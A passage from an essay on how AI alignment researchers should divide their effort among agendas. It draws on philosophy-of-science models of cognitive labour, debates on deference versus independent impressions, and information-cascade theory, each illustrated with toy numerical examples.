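| 60–40 | 1.6 times | 61% |
| 55–45 | about the same | about 100% |

If researchers are split 60–40 between the better and weaker approaches, a newcomer who would be half as productive on the weaker one should join the better one. The weaker approach has too few people, but her fit matters more. At 80–20, the same person should join the weaker approach. So fit should usually decide which approach someone joins when a field is roughly balanced, but only an extreme difference in fit justifies joining a badly overcrowded approach.

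The gain from moving people depends on how productive they are afterward. If 25 people leave the better approach when the split is 80–20, and each is fully productive in the new work, the field's chance of success rises to 0.74. If each is only half as productive there, it rises to 0.71, about half the gain. The first 25 altruists to notice the gap and respond won't necessarily be those who would lose the least productivity by moving. It would be better for each to ask whether she would lose less than her colleagues would.

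It is hard to find out whether researchers choosing for themselves reach a good split. 80,000 Hours says that judging personal fit takes only a comparison with others in the same line of work, while judging comparative advantage means knowing how good other people would be at all of their options. It suggests asking hiring managers how the other candidates compare and what those candidates would do if they didn't get the job. It also suspects that comparative advantage matters less in large groups, because one person more or less makes little difference there. By that reasoning, comparative advantage should matter in alignment research, because the field is small and research leads are scarce.

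Choosing by comparative advantage can also lead people away from the problem they consider most important. 80,000 Hours mentions Greg Lewis, who had studied medicine and chose to work on biological risks partly because few people in his community had that background. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* argues more generally that people should be willing to work on causes that aren't their first choice, or that they don't even find compelling, if they have a comparative advantage there. By the same reasoning, a researcher who favors interpretability could spend her career on theory. These articles offer arguments and anecdotes but no data on how often people choose this way.

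### Researchers who want the credit

Kitcher thought that a community of selfish scientists might divide its labour better than a community of truth-seekers who all pick the best-looking method. He imagined chemists who want only to win a prize for finding the structure of a molecule. He assumed that if a method succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to have made the discovery, so each chemist's chance of winning with a given method falls as more people work on it.

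With n people on the first method and N − n on the second, a chemist on the first method gains by switching if

p2(N − n + 1) / (N − n + 1) > p1(n) / n

The left-hand side is her chance of winning the prize after she switches, and the right-hand side is her chance now. A split is stable when nobody on either method would gain by switching.

In the two-approach example, if all 100 people work on the better approach, each has about a 0.005 chance of winning. A single person on the weaker approach would have a chance of nearly 0.015, so people switch until the split settles at 66–34, where a person on either approach has a chance of about 0.007. The field's chance of success is then about 0.73, compared with 0.74 for the best split. Although nobody in this community cares whether the problem gets solved, they do far better than the chemists who all chose the method most likely to work.

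They still put too many people on the better approach, because each person's chance of winning the prize is an average share of her group's chance of success, regardless of how much she adds to it. At 66–34, the last person to join the better approach has a 0.0073 chance of winning but adds only about 0.0009 to the field's chance of success. The rest of her chance is lost by her colleagues. She would add about three times as much to the field's chance by joining the weaker approach.

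When two approaches are this similar, the error barely lowers the chance of success. The loss is larger when one approach is a long shot. In a field of 100, prize-seekers all avoid an approach whose ceiling is below about 0.10, because even someone working on it alone would have a worse chance of the prize than each person has on the favourite. Altruists would still send someone to an approach with a ceiling of 0.004. If the weaker approach has a ceiling of 0.05, altruists put 27 people on it and have a 0.52 chance of success, while prize-seekers put nobody on it and have a 0.50 chance. The difference is small, but it adds up if a field has many long shots, each with a small chance of being the only approach that works.

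Critical mass is a more serious problem for prize-seekers. With 40 people needed on each approach and all 100 on the better one, a researcher who switched alone would see her chance of winning fall from 0.005 to 0.0006. So nobody switches, and the field stays at 100–0 with a 0.50 chance of success when 0.80 is possible. Kitcher's remedy was a little autocracy, in which a laboratory director can take her graduate students with her, making the group large enough for its members to benefit from switching. Here a laboratory of 13 is enough to raise each member's chance to 0.0057, slightly more than she would get by going back alone. Others then follow one by one until the field settles at 63–37, with a chance of success just under 0.80.

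Kitcher expected critics to say that real scientists don't know these probabilities. He answered that they often have a rough sense that a method has too many or too few people, and that his numbers are an idealization of that sense. He also listed motives that could spread people across methods, such as perseverance, personal investment in an idea, and national or political loyalty.

### The case for rewarding whoever is first

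Science does have a reward of roughly this kind in the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it and little or nothing to those close behind. Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats the rule as a way of distributing people among research programmes, and argues that it works especially well where any success after the first brings society little additional benefit. Finding a proof that someone has already published, for example, adds little. A rule that gave runners-up full credit would draw researchers to programmes that were likely to succeed but also likely to finish second.

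In alignment, a second success could be worth a lot, because developers can use two techniques together. A second method that reaches the same answer is also evidence that the first was right. If Strevens is right about when the priority rule works well, it suits alignment poorly.

The rule may also distribute its rewards less evenly than the lottery suggests. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2020) dispute the idea that it fairly rewards people for the benefits they produce, because of how news of a discovery spreads through a scientific community. If well-connected researchers are more likely to get the credit, less connected researchers have the most reason to leave a crowded approach. That could help to spread people out, but they are probably not the people best placed to lead a new agenda.

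Romero (2017) objects in *Novelty versus Replicability* that Kitcher and Strevens's case depends on findings being replicable. A field that can't trust its announced discoveries needs people to repeat them, but the priority rule discourages this because whoever repeats a result was not the first to find it.

In the two-approach example, if ten of the 100 researchers checked other people's solutions instead of looking for their own, the best split of the remaining 90 would have a chance of success of about 0.72 instead of 0.74. The checking would be worthwhile if it made the field's successes even a few percent more reliable. But checkers can't win the prize, so no one in a field of prize-seekers would choose to check.

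### Novelty as a rule of thumb

Some researchers look for things nobody has tried, without counting colleagues or estimating probabilities. An early simulation by Weisberg and Muldoon, *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, seemed to show that this works very well. Simulated scientists moved around a grid of 101 by 101 research approaches, in which the valuable approaches formed two hills. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, and "mavericks" avoided them. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks found the valuable approaches much faster, and that a few mavericks made the followers around them more productive.

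*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reported errors in the program. Followers should have moved to a visited approach only if it was more valuable than their own, but the program also let them move to an equally valuable one. As a result, most of them moved back and forth between two worthless approaches. Members of a control group, who ignored their colleagues, stood still 98% of the time.

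With the errors corrected, 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares without mavericks and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks made their own discoveries but didn't make anyone else more productive. In populations of 100, the corrected control group took a median of 41 steps to find both peaks, and the mavericks took 54. The fastest scientists took 37 steps, and all of them followed the rule of steering away from their neighbours.

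Mavericks resemble the altruists who look at current headcounts, except that those altruists avoid approaches where people are working now, while mavericks avoid any approach that has ever been tried. Alexander and colleagues point out that this could hurt mavericks if scientists sometimes wrongly report a good approach as worthless, because mavericks would never revisit it. Alignment researchers have weak evidence about which approaches work, so if someone tried an idea and gave up, that is little reason to reject it.

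These criticisms don't apply to Kitcher's result or Strevens's. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between people working on different projects and people using different rules to choose their projects. Kitcher and Strevens explain how scientists who all follow the same rule can end up on different projects. Weisberg and Muldoon claimed that a mixture of rules helps, but the corrected simulation doesn't support that claim. Alexander and colleagues also tested more rugged landscapes, where the value of one choice depends on many others. On those landscapes, whether scientists gained by copying each other's improvements depended on the landscape's shape, which real scientists don't know.

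### When a bigger camp means a bigger prize

De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, argue that scientists can compete for a prize only if they agree on which problems matter, what counts as a solution, and how much a solution is worth. They call such an agreement a standard and say that Kitcher's model implicitly assumes there is just one.

Suppose instead that a field contains several camps, each with its own standard. Members of a camp compete with each other, which gives them a reason to spread out over different projects. But they all gain when the camp grows, because a larger camp has more people who care about its problems, and more recognition, funding and jobs. De Langhe and Greiff compare this to computer operating systems, which attract users partly because they already have many users. They conclude that competition doesn't spread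 people across camps the way it spreads them across projects within a camp.

In the two-approach example, suppose that the prize for success on an approach grows in proportion to the number of people working on it. Each person's share of the prize then stays the same as colleagues join, so each researcher prefers the approach that is more likely to succeed. Starting from a 66–34 split, everyone moves to the better approach, and the chance of success falls from 0.73 to 0.50. If fewer than about 17 of the 100 researchers start on the better approach, they all end up on the weaker one, and the chance of success is 0.30.

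Real rewards probably lie between Kitcher's fixed prize and one that grows in proportion to the camp's size. Still, the calculation shows that changing the reward can reverse the effect of self-interest. How fast a camp's rewards grow with its size depends on how citations, jobs and funding are allocated.

### Whether alignment has a prize to win

Kitcher's chemists could tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so somebody could award their prize. Alignment researchers may not be able to tell whether a solution to the whole problem is correct, and if they can't, nobody could award a prize for it.

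Slow validation weakens the incentive even when validation eventually comes. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* distinguishes a finding's disclosure, which has a clear date, from its validation by the community, which can take much longer. The most novel discoveries often take longest to validate. A researcher who wants credit within a few years therefore has a reason to avoid the unfamiliar approaches that most need people.

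Kitcher also considers a prize that can come late. In his model of rival theories, scientists want posterity to remember them as early champions of the theory that won. They divide themselves in proportion to the theories' probabilities, so if two theories have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, 51 out of 100 scientists choose the first and 49 choose the second. This kind of prize may motivate some alignment researchers, but they would have to give up present rewards for a reputation that may come decades later, and those who expect powerful AI within a few years may not think there is time for that.

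Alignment also lacks the single standard that De Langhe and Greiff think the prize requires. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals, which amount to three standards, and a success by one standard may not impress people who hold another.

Some parts of the field fit the model better. Theoretical work can produce proofs that others can check, and a team that breaks a proposed safeguard can demonstrate the break. Researchers who compete over such results have a reason to spread out over different ways of getting them. But credit could also pull people towards agendas whose successes are easy to recognize. Suppose success on the weaker approach is just as useful as before but earns credit only half the time. Prize-seekers then settle at an 88–12 split instead of 66–34, and the field's chance of success drops from 0.73 to 0.63.

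## Acting on one's own judgement or on pooled judgement

The researchers in the two-approach example start with the same estimates. Real researchers form theirs partly by studying an approach and partly by noticing what other people think of it. Suppose a researcher has looked hard at interpretability and finds it unconvincing, but several people she respects are devoting their careers to it. She has to decide how far their confidence should change her mind, and then whether to choose her work by her own opinion or by the one she reaches after taking theirs into account.

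### Independent impressions and all-things-considered credences

Her independent impression is what she believes before she gives weight to the mere fact that others believe something else. Her all-things-considered credence is the probability she assigns after also weighing their opinions and reliability. Other people can still change her impression with arguments, as when an interpretability researcher convinces her that the work is promising by explaining why. If she only thinks that he is clever and must have his reasons, her all-things-considered credence changes but her impression does not.

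According to *Independent impression*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, the idea goes back to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others". Hal Finney asked the blog's readers for a name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, suggested "independent impression". In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended keeping impressions and beliefs apart. The economist Robin Hanson replied that there are many degrees of indirection between the two, and asked which of them a fact someone has just looked up in an encyclopedia would be.

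Interest revived in 2017 with Grace's *Impression track records* and Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Greg Lewis, who had moved from medicine to biological risks, reached the distinction on his own and called the two numbers "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". In September 2021 Michael Aird turned the distinction into working habits. He keeps track of both numbers, feels free to report an impression that differs from what experts think, and makes clear which of the two he is giving.

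### Forming a view, reporting it and choosing by it

People form a view, report it to others and choose their work based on it. The best policy may differ for each step, and it is easiest to settle for reporting.

The draft explainer *EA Concepts* gives an example with two equally good weather forecasters. Aaron's impression is that there is a 60% chance of rain and Max's is 80%, so both should end up at 70%. Aaron speaks first. Max averages the two numbers and tells Aaron 70%. Aaron averages that with his own 60% and ends up at 65%, because he has counted his own impression twice. If Max had reported his impression of 80%, both would have reached 70%.

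Lewis describes the same error among three people. Adam's impression is 0.8, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4, so the average is about 0.53. If Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 by the time Charlie asks her, he gets an average of 0.6. Lewis thinks people should defer far more than they do, but because of this problem he concludes that the impression is usually the more helpful number to publish. Aird gives the same reason, avoiding information cascades, in which people copy one another and later opinions add no evidence.

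Grace suggested going further and keeping separate track records for impressions and beliefs, since having good impressions and combining everyone's impressions well may be different skills. People use track records to decide how much weight to give a source, and a record of beliefs is a poor guide because beliefs already include other people's views. But people mostly hear beliefs, because someone whose impression differs from her belief suspects that the impression is wrong and would look worse if she advertised it. Alignment researchers could keep such records for predictions that resolve soon, such as whether a technique will work on the next generation of models, but they can't yet score predictions about which agenda will solve the problem.

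People disagree about whether to rely on their own judgement or pooled judgement when choosing work. Aird's impression is that an unrecoverable dystopia may be more likely than human extinction and deserves more attention. Few people who have thought a lot about such risks share that impression, so his all-things-considered belief is closer to what most of them think, and he uses that belief to guide his research and career.

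### The case for pooled judgement

Lewis defends a strong form of what he calls epistemic modesty. He argues that in virtually all cases, people should base their confidence on the balance of opinion among their epistemic superiors and their epistemic peers, meaning people as likely as they are to judge the question correctly. In his view, they should give their own convictions no more weight than those of one other peer.

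His basic argument is from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They talk until each knows all of the other's reasons, but Adam's credence that it is an oak is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knows only these numbers has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 0.6. Over ten thousand such trees, he would do better than someone who always sided with Adam. Adam knows that Beatrice is his peer, so he should move to 0.6 too. He may feel that she is missing something, but that is no reason to favour his own view, because she feels the same about him.

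Adam might want to take the average and then adjust it slightly towards his own reading of the leaves. Lewis answers that this would count Adam's reading twice, because the average already includes it. Pooling also helps more when more people contribute. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average falls with the square root of their number, so an average of 100 opinions has about a tenth of the typical error of a single opinion.

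This applies to a newcomer who has read about alignment for six months and settled on an agenda. Lewis asks how much an outsider should change their view when one more person with a few months of study joins one side of a dispute that divides the experts. The answer is hardly at all, and the newcomer should give her own opinion no more weight just because it is hers. If she thinks she has an argument that the experts have missed, Lewis recommends that she publish it and see whether they change their minds. If they barely do, the argument was probably weaker than she thought.

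The method needs a group of experts to defer to, and Lewis admits that this group can be hard to find. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would have said that vastly more powerful explosives were impossible, while physicists on the atomic bomb project would have said they were possible. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because believers are more likely to take up the subject. Alignment has the same problem, because the people who know most about an agenda are those who work on it, and many of them joined because they already thought it promising.

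Lewis recommends low confidence in every answer when experts are divided and nobody can tell which camp is closer to the truth. That may be right for alignment agendas, but it doesn't tell anyone what to work on.

### Nanda's reasons for forming a view of one's own

If pooled judgement is usually more accurate, it is puzzling why anyone should think a question through for themselves. Matheson (2022) states in *Why Think for Yourself* that doing so is almost never the best available way to reach the answer. Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, gave an alignment researcher's response to this puzzle the same year.

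Newcomers to the field hear that they should "form an inside view", which roughly means reasoning from sensible premises to a conclusion about what to work on, without relying on the authority of others. Nanda thought this meant he had to work out for himself, before he graduated, whether AI was a real danger and which research directions were useful. Many clever people disagreed about this, so the task seemed impossible, and the anxiety almost made him give up on the field. He got past it by trying different kinds of work, with three internships in one year, in theoretical safety work, fairness and bias, and interpretability. He then joined Anthropic to do interpretability research without being sure it was the best option, and his views on why the work mattered became clearer as he did it.

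Nanda considered four reasons for forming one's own view. One is accuracy, because people who defer may trust the wrong person. He was unconvinced by this because he thought it fairly easy to find people who were cleverer than he was and had thought about a problem for longer, and he could average the opinions of several.

Another reason to form one's own view is the health of the community. One person's view may be less accurate than those of the best researchers, but its errors are different, so she may notice something they missed. Independent views also help to prevent information cascades. Nanda thought this reason was legitimate but would spend no more than 5% of his effort on it.

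The third is motivation, since it is hard to work on something one doesn't believe in. He said this varied between people and mattered a great deal to him.

The last is research quality. A researcher makes many small decisions every day, and a picture of why the work matters and what is going on helps her make them well. Nanda distinguished research quality from whether the agenda will turn out to be useful. Pure mathematicians also need good research taste, and a safety researcher can do good research that does nothing to reduce the risk.

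He ranked motivation first, research quality and impact joint second, and community health a distant last. He seems to have used "impact" to mean accuracy about what helps, which is odd because he had just said that reason did not convince him.

To stay motivated and do good research, a researcher needs a picture of the problem that she understands and cares about, but she can get it from someone else. Nanda thought that the point of a mentor was to lend such a picture, and that his own work had improved mainly because he could ask Chris Olah, who led the interpretability research, for advice and intuitions. Only accuracy and community health require researchers to form their views independently, and he gave little weight to community health. His argument therefore supports understanding the agenda one has chosen much more strongly than it supports choosing an agenda by one's own judgement.

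His own practice fits this reading. He tried hard to form his own views but deferred a lot in big decisions, because he expected pooled judgement to be more accurate. He compared forming an inside view to doing a doctorate, which takes years and covers one narrow topic, and thought people could act well before they had an inside view. A good engineer or research assistant might never need one and could rely on somebody they trusted. He suggested spending perhaps 10% of one's time on high-level strategy in the long run, and more when a big career decision was close.

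Nanda also judged whom to trust by whether they would find out if they were wrong. Mathematicians learn whether their proofs work, but moral philosophers get much less feedback of this kind, so he felt freer to disagree with the philosophers. By this test, it is fairly safe to defer to experts about specific techniques, because experiments can contradict them. There is less reason to defer to them about which agenda will eventually make very powerful systems safe, since nobody has yet had feedback on that question.

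### Ten researchers with ten rival views

Nanda illustrated the research-quality argument with a toy example in which the world has ten good AI safety researchers who all believe different things. A newcomer who trusts them equally should put 10% credence on each view. But Nanda argued that she will get much more done if she picks one researcher at random, adopts that person's views completely and commits fully to their agenda. He said this has a much higher expected value than acting on a mixture of the ten views, even if only one of them is right.

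Whether he is right depends on how output grows with focus. Suppose a newcomer who gives an agenda a share f of her time produces f^a units of work on it, and only work on the correct agenda counts. If she commits to one agenda, she produces one unit with a 10% chance of counting, so the expected value is 0.1. If she gives a tenth of her time to each agenda, she is certain to do some useful work, but only 0.1^a units.

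If output grows with the square of focus (a = 2), full commitment has an expected value of 0.1 and an even split has 0.01. If output is linear in focus (a = 1), both have an expected value of 0.1. If it grows with the square root of focus (a = 0.5), the even split has 0.32, about three times as much as full commitment. The argument therefore depends on increasing returns to depth, meaning that a researcher's second year on an agenda is worth more than her first.

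That is plausible at least at the start, because each agenda has a body of ideas to absorb before anyone can contribute. Suppose output is linear, but learning any agenda takes 5% of a newcomer's available time. Learning ten agendas would then take half her time. She gets 0.05 from splitting her time evenly and 0.095 from committing to one agenda. Most research training probably takes more than 5%.

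The example also assumes that the ten views are mutually exclusive. If each researcher is partly right, or if an idea from one agenda solves a problem in another, a newcomer who knows two or three agendas may produce something that a specialist couldn't.

Nanda's conclusion doesn't contradict the case for spreading the field's effort, because returns can increase with one person's time on an agenda and still diminish with the number of people on it. But the field's chance of having a newcomer on the correct agenda depends on how newcomers choose. If ten newcomers each choose one of the ten researchers at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one ends up on the correct agenda. If they all pick the most famous researcher, and fame is no guide to who is right, the chance is 10%. If they arrange to pick different researchers, it is 100%. Each newcomer has the same 10% chance of being right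 in all three cases, so none has a personal reason to care which method the group uses.

### Whose judgement should choose the agenda

The argument for deferring is stronger for some parts of the choice than for others. One person who replied to Soares's argument about stacking tries to develop his own view and uses it to narrow the options to agendas he finds plausible, but is much more willing to defer when making the final choice among them. This keeps him off agendas he thinks are hopeless, where his motivation and his judgement in daily research would suffer. He also avoids relying on a small difference between his impressions of two plausible agendas, where one person's estimate is least reliable.

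Deference can also let people follow their comparative advantage. In an example Aird gives, Alice's impression is that X is very important, but she is far better suited to Y, which Bob thinks is very important. If each trusts the other's judgement to some extent, they may agree that Alice should do Y and Bob should do X. Nanda similarly thinks nearly every safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get funding and enough people to carry it out, even when he thinks the agenda is worthless. Newcomers help bring this about when they join the agenda that suits them best and defer to others on whether it is worthwhile.

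A reader of Aird's post made three arguments for the opposite policy. First, if everyone acts on a similar pooled belief, the field may put too much into the single most likely scenario, whereas work based on independent impressions will roughly reflect the whole range of its members' opinions. Second, people know their own impressions in more detail than the beliefs they borrow. Someone who takes a job out of deference may later talk to the person she deferred to, understand that person's view better, and learn that the job isn't useful on that view. Third, people may be more motivated when the path from their work to its benefits makes sense to them.

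Aird accepted most of the last two points but disputed the first. He argued that pooled beliefs need not lead everyone to the same choice, because people can keep track of how uncertain those beliefs are and take a portfolio approach. The reader answered that people also have to see where effort currently goes. He suggested deferring when somebody offers a job or other incentive, since the offer suggests that someone with a view of the whole field has noticed a shortage. The offer is a reasonable clue, but an employer may also be hiring because it shares the fashionable opinion.

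The disagreement about motivation is partly a matter of degree. If a researcher is less productive on an agenda she doesn't believe in, her disbelief can be treated like a poor fit. Her disbelief should then usually decide her choice when the field is roughly balanced, but not when the approach she believes in is badly overcrowded.

### Working on a theory without believing it

Philosophers of science have long distinguished believing a theory from pursuing it. In the 1970s Larry Laudan wrote of a "context of pursuit", the stage at which researchers work on promising but unconfirmed theories. Kitcher was wary of relying on this distinction alone. In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher tries to say what attitude a scientist should have towards a theory she pursues without believing.

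Fleisher imagines an entomologist, Ellie, who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic, and Ellie agrees that this is more likely. She still pursues a rival theory, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, because few people are working on it. She publishes arguments for it, answers objections and plans her research around it. She sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside her professional life she admits that she doesn't believe it.

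Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. People should not believe something they consider more likely false than true, but they can reasonably endorse it, as long as they don't know it to be false. They can also reasonably keep endorsing a theory after contrary evidence that should end their belief in it, because a field loses something if researchers abandon costly programmes at the first serious objection. Researchers can endorse a theory partly for what doing so contributes to the field. In Fleisher's formal version, the value of endorsing a theory rises with a researcher's marginal contribution, which is affected by her access to equipment, contacts and enthusiasm.

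In his example, one theory has an 80% chance of being true and its rival has 20%. If 100 researchers already work on the favourite, and the return curve is the same as in the two-approach example, one more person would add about 37 times as much to the field's chance of establishing the truth by working on the rival as by joining the favourite. The best split puts 64 researchers on the favourite and 36 on the rival, which gives the field a 93% chance of establishing the truth, compared with 79% if everyone works on the favourite.

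Fleisher thinks Kitcher was wrong to exclude concern for the community's success from individual rationality, because a theory that includes it explains how good researchers already behave. Someone deciding what to work on doesn't need to settle this dispute, since she would do the same thing either way.

Nanda's newcomer who puts 10% credence on a view and then adopts it fully is doing something close to endorsement. But the newcomer picks a view at random or by personal fit, while Ellie looks for the theory that too few people are pursuing.

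Endorsement can mislead people outside a research community who read what its members write. Ellie asserts in print a theory that she thinks is probably wrong. Other entomologists know how to read such claims, but alignment researchers' readers include funders, newcomers and officials, who may take advocacy for sincere confidence. Labelling which number one is reporting, as Aird does, would prevent that. Lewis describes a similar compromise, in which someone builds her own model and argues publicly that the experts are wrong while accepting that she is probably mistaken. This makes sense because many people doing it have a good chance, together, of finding a better path. He doubts that everyone can manage it psychologically, and suspects that people who do groundbreaking research may generally need to be overconfident.

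Lewis also has a reason to want such a compromise, because strong modesty seems to undermine itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject views like his, so a modest person should apparently give modesty up. His answer is to be modest about everything except modesty, which he admits is inelegant. Fleisher's *How to Endorse Conciliationism* defends the broader view that people should adjust their beliefs when they discover disagreement, and proposes that its supporters endorse it instead of believing it.

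In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén focuses more on what experts tell others. When a patient asks a second doctor for an opinion, the doctor may set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and tests suggest to her, even if she privately believes the first doctor. Dellsén calls the view a doctor gives in her professional role "expert acceptance", and argues that keeping this view independent is valuable even if experts' beliefs should reflect everyone's opinion. Experts can still share arguments and data, but they lose independence when they accept a claim just because a colleague does.

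Independent judgement benefits the people who rely on the group. Suppose that a claim has an even chance of being true, and that each of two doctors accepts it 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If both accept it independently, the chance that it is true rises to 94%. If the second doctor always copies the first, the chance rises only to 80%, the same as if one doctor had accepted it. Copying doesn't make the second doctor less accurate, but a patient who has already asked the first learns nothing more by asking her.

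Dellsén offers a general proof that agreement among more independent experts is better evidence, other things being equal. One of the things he holds equal is how likely each group is to agree on a true claim. Critics object that his result depends mostly on this assumption. A group whose members follow one another agrees more often overall, so if it agrees no more often on truths, it must agree more often on falsehoods. Holding agreement on falsehoods equal instead would reverse the result. The argument therefore needs a reason to think that deference mostly adds false agreement. There is one if the experts know different things, because an expert who copies her colleague skips the checks that only she could make.

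In alignment, likewise, ten endorsements of an agenda by people who each examined it from a different background are much stronger evidence for it than ten by people who trust the same mentor. But Dellsén calls this benefit only one consideration among others, and independence may slow down agreement. Dellsén later described the reason for thinking independently as altruistic, and limited it to people whom others might consult. An alignment researcher whose views guide newcomers or funders has a duty to think independently that an engineer on her team may not have. Dellsén's argument and the second-opinion example require people only to report their own impressions, not to choose their work by them.

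### What happens if everyone follows the same rule

Each policy has different effects when a whole field adopts it. Suppose the 100 researchers in the two-approach example no longer agree on how far the better approach is ahead. The true gap between the ceilings is 0.2, and the researchers' impressions of it form a bell curve centred on that value. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical impression lies from the true gap, measures how much they disagree.

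If each researcher works on the approach she thinks is better, the split depends on how their impressions differ. If they pool their impressions and all work on the favourite, they all join the better approach. If they instead use the pooled impressions to estimate each approach's ceiling, and then each in turn joins the approach where she would add most, they reach the best split.

| Rule that all 100 researchers follow | Split | Field's chance of success |
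|---|---|---|
| Own impression, wide disagreement (standard deviation 0.4) | 69–31 | 0.72 |
| Own impression, moderate disagreement (0.2) | 84–16 | 0.66 |
| Own impression, little disagreement (0.1) | 98–2 | 0.52 |
| Pooled favourite | 100–0 | 0.50 |
| Pooled credence plus marginal value | 55–45 | 0.74 |

With wide disagreement, 31 of the 100 researchers are wrong about which approach is better. Pooling would correct them all, because the average of 100 independent impressions has a typical error of only 0.04, far less than the 0.2 gap between the approaches. But the field's chance of success would fall from 0.72 to 0.50, because those 31 researchers would stop working on an approach that the others had left alone.

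Following one's own impression is therefore a fair substitute for coordination when researchers really disagree. It doesn't require them to know how many people work on each approach or to choose in turn. But the resulting split of effort doesn't depend on marginal value, and it gets worse as researchers' views converge, whether because they have learned more or because they had the same teachers.

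Disagreement is also less helpful when many of the available approaches are useless. Suppose two of the field's ten approaches have ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3 and the other eight can never work. If impressions are so unreliable that the 100 researchers spread themselves evenly, 80 of them work on approaches that can't succeed, and the chance of success is 0.31. If they all followed the pooled favourite, it would be 0.50. If they pooled their estimates and then chose by marginal value, it would be 0.74, provided that the pooled estimates identify the useless approaches.

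In the version with two approaches, nearly all of the gain from the last rule comes from looking at marginal value, and the pooled estimates don't have to be accurate. In the version with ten, the researchers need pooled judgement to know which approaches are worth working on. They also need to know how many people work on each approach. If a researcher can't find out how many do, and trusts that her colleagues' impressions differ from hers for good reasons, she will do little harm by choosing among the plausible agendas based on her own impressions.

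## How researchers copy and learn from one another

Researchers who follow their own impressions spread out only as far as those impressions differ, and watching one another changes their impressions. A researcher choosing an agenda can see which ones her colleagues have joined and has good reason to consider that, but she usually can't see how much each colleague knew when choosing. In the early 1990s, economists showed that sensible people who learn from one another's choices in this way can settle on the wrong option, even when they collectively know enough to find the right one.

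### How an information cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how an information cascade, the chain of copying that Aird wants to avoid, gets started. In the model, people decide one after another whether to adopt some behaviour. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that is right more often than not, and can see what everyone before her chose but not their signals.

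Suppose researchers choose between two agendas, one better than the other, and at first have no reason to favour either. Each researcher studies the question alone and reaches a conclusion that is right 70% of the time. She then joins the agenda that is more likely to be better, or follows her own conclusion if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The first researcher has only her own signal, so she follows it. The second can work out her signal from her choice. If it matches his, he joins her agenda. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he follows his own. If the third finds both of them on the same agenda, she knows that two signals favour it, so she joins them even if her own points the other way. The fourth knows that the third would have joined whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was and joins too, as does everyone after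 him.

If the first two researchers split, their signals cancel out, and the third is back where the first one started. Within each pair, both are right with probability 0.7², or 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3², or 0.09. The chance that the field locks onto the worse agenda is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.155

In about 99% of cases, a cascade has started by the time ten people have chosen. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people flip a coin when their evidence is evenly balanced. This assumption makes the choices less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25%.

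If 100 researchers compared their signals, the majority would favour the worse agenda less than once in 10,000 times. But on average only the first three or four choices reveal anything about the researchers' signals, so the field is about as reliable as a majority vote of five people.

A researcher who joins a cascade is choosing sensibly, since she is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% if she goes by her own signal. But the people who choose after her can no longer learn anything from her choice. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, calls this harm to later choosers the herd externality. In his example, 100 people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, and general opinion slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of them have private signals favouring B, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The next person's signal cancels hers, so he goes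 by general opinion and picks A. Everyone after him does the same, and all 100 eat at the restaurant that is almost certainly worse.

A cascade also allocates effort badly. In the two-approach example, a cascade puts all 100 people on the better approach 84.5% of the time and on the weaker one otherwise, for an average chance of success of about 0.47. If each researcher followed her own signal, the split would be about 70–30 in favor of the better approach, and the chance of success would be 0.72.

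### When nobody finds the right option

Two agendas are a simple case, because somebody can always try the other one. Banerjee's main model has a continuous range of options, only one of which is any good. A share α of the people have a lead pointing to one option, and each lead is right with probability β. The rest have no lead, so they follow somebody else. The chance that nobody ever tries the right option, however many people there are, is

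(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

If half the people have a lead and 30% of leads are right, this chance is about 54%. If 100 such people had chosen without seeing one another's choices, about 15 would have picked the right option.

The trouble comes when someone without a lead follows an earlier choice, because the next person sees two people on the same option and can't tell that the second knew nothing. Similarly, when a newcomer joins an agenda because she has to start somewhere, the next newcomer sees her choice as evidence that the agenda is good.

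Banerjee considers whether rewarding originality would reduce herding. If the first person to find the right option gets a larger prize than those who follow, people stick with their own leads longer, but enough followers on one option will eventually outweigh the prize. If followers get nearly as much as the first person, the prize changes nothing, and two people on one option still start a herd. He mentions academia as a place with such rewards, and gives researchers picking a "hot" topic as an example of herding.

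### Leaders and small surprises

Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a field can be right considerably less often when the first person to choose is slightly better informed. Suppose everyone's signal is right 70% of the time except the first person's. If hers is right 71% of the time, the second person always does best to follow her, and so does everyone else, so the field is right 71% of the time. If hers is right only 69% of the time, the second person goes by his own signal when they disagree, later people learn from both, and the field is right about 80% of the time. They conclude that it may be desirable for the least well-informed people to choose first, although they doubt that this would happen by itself. The best-informed people probably tend to go first, since they gain least by waiting.

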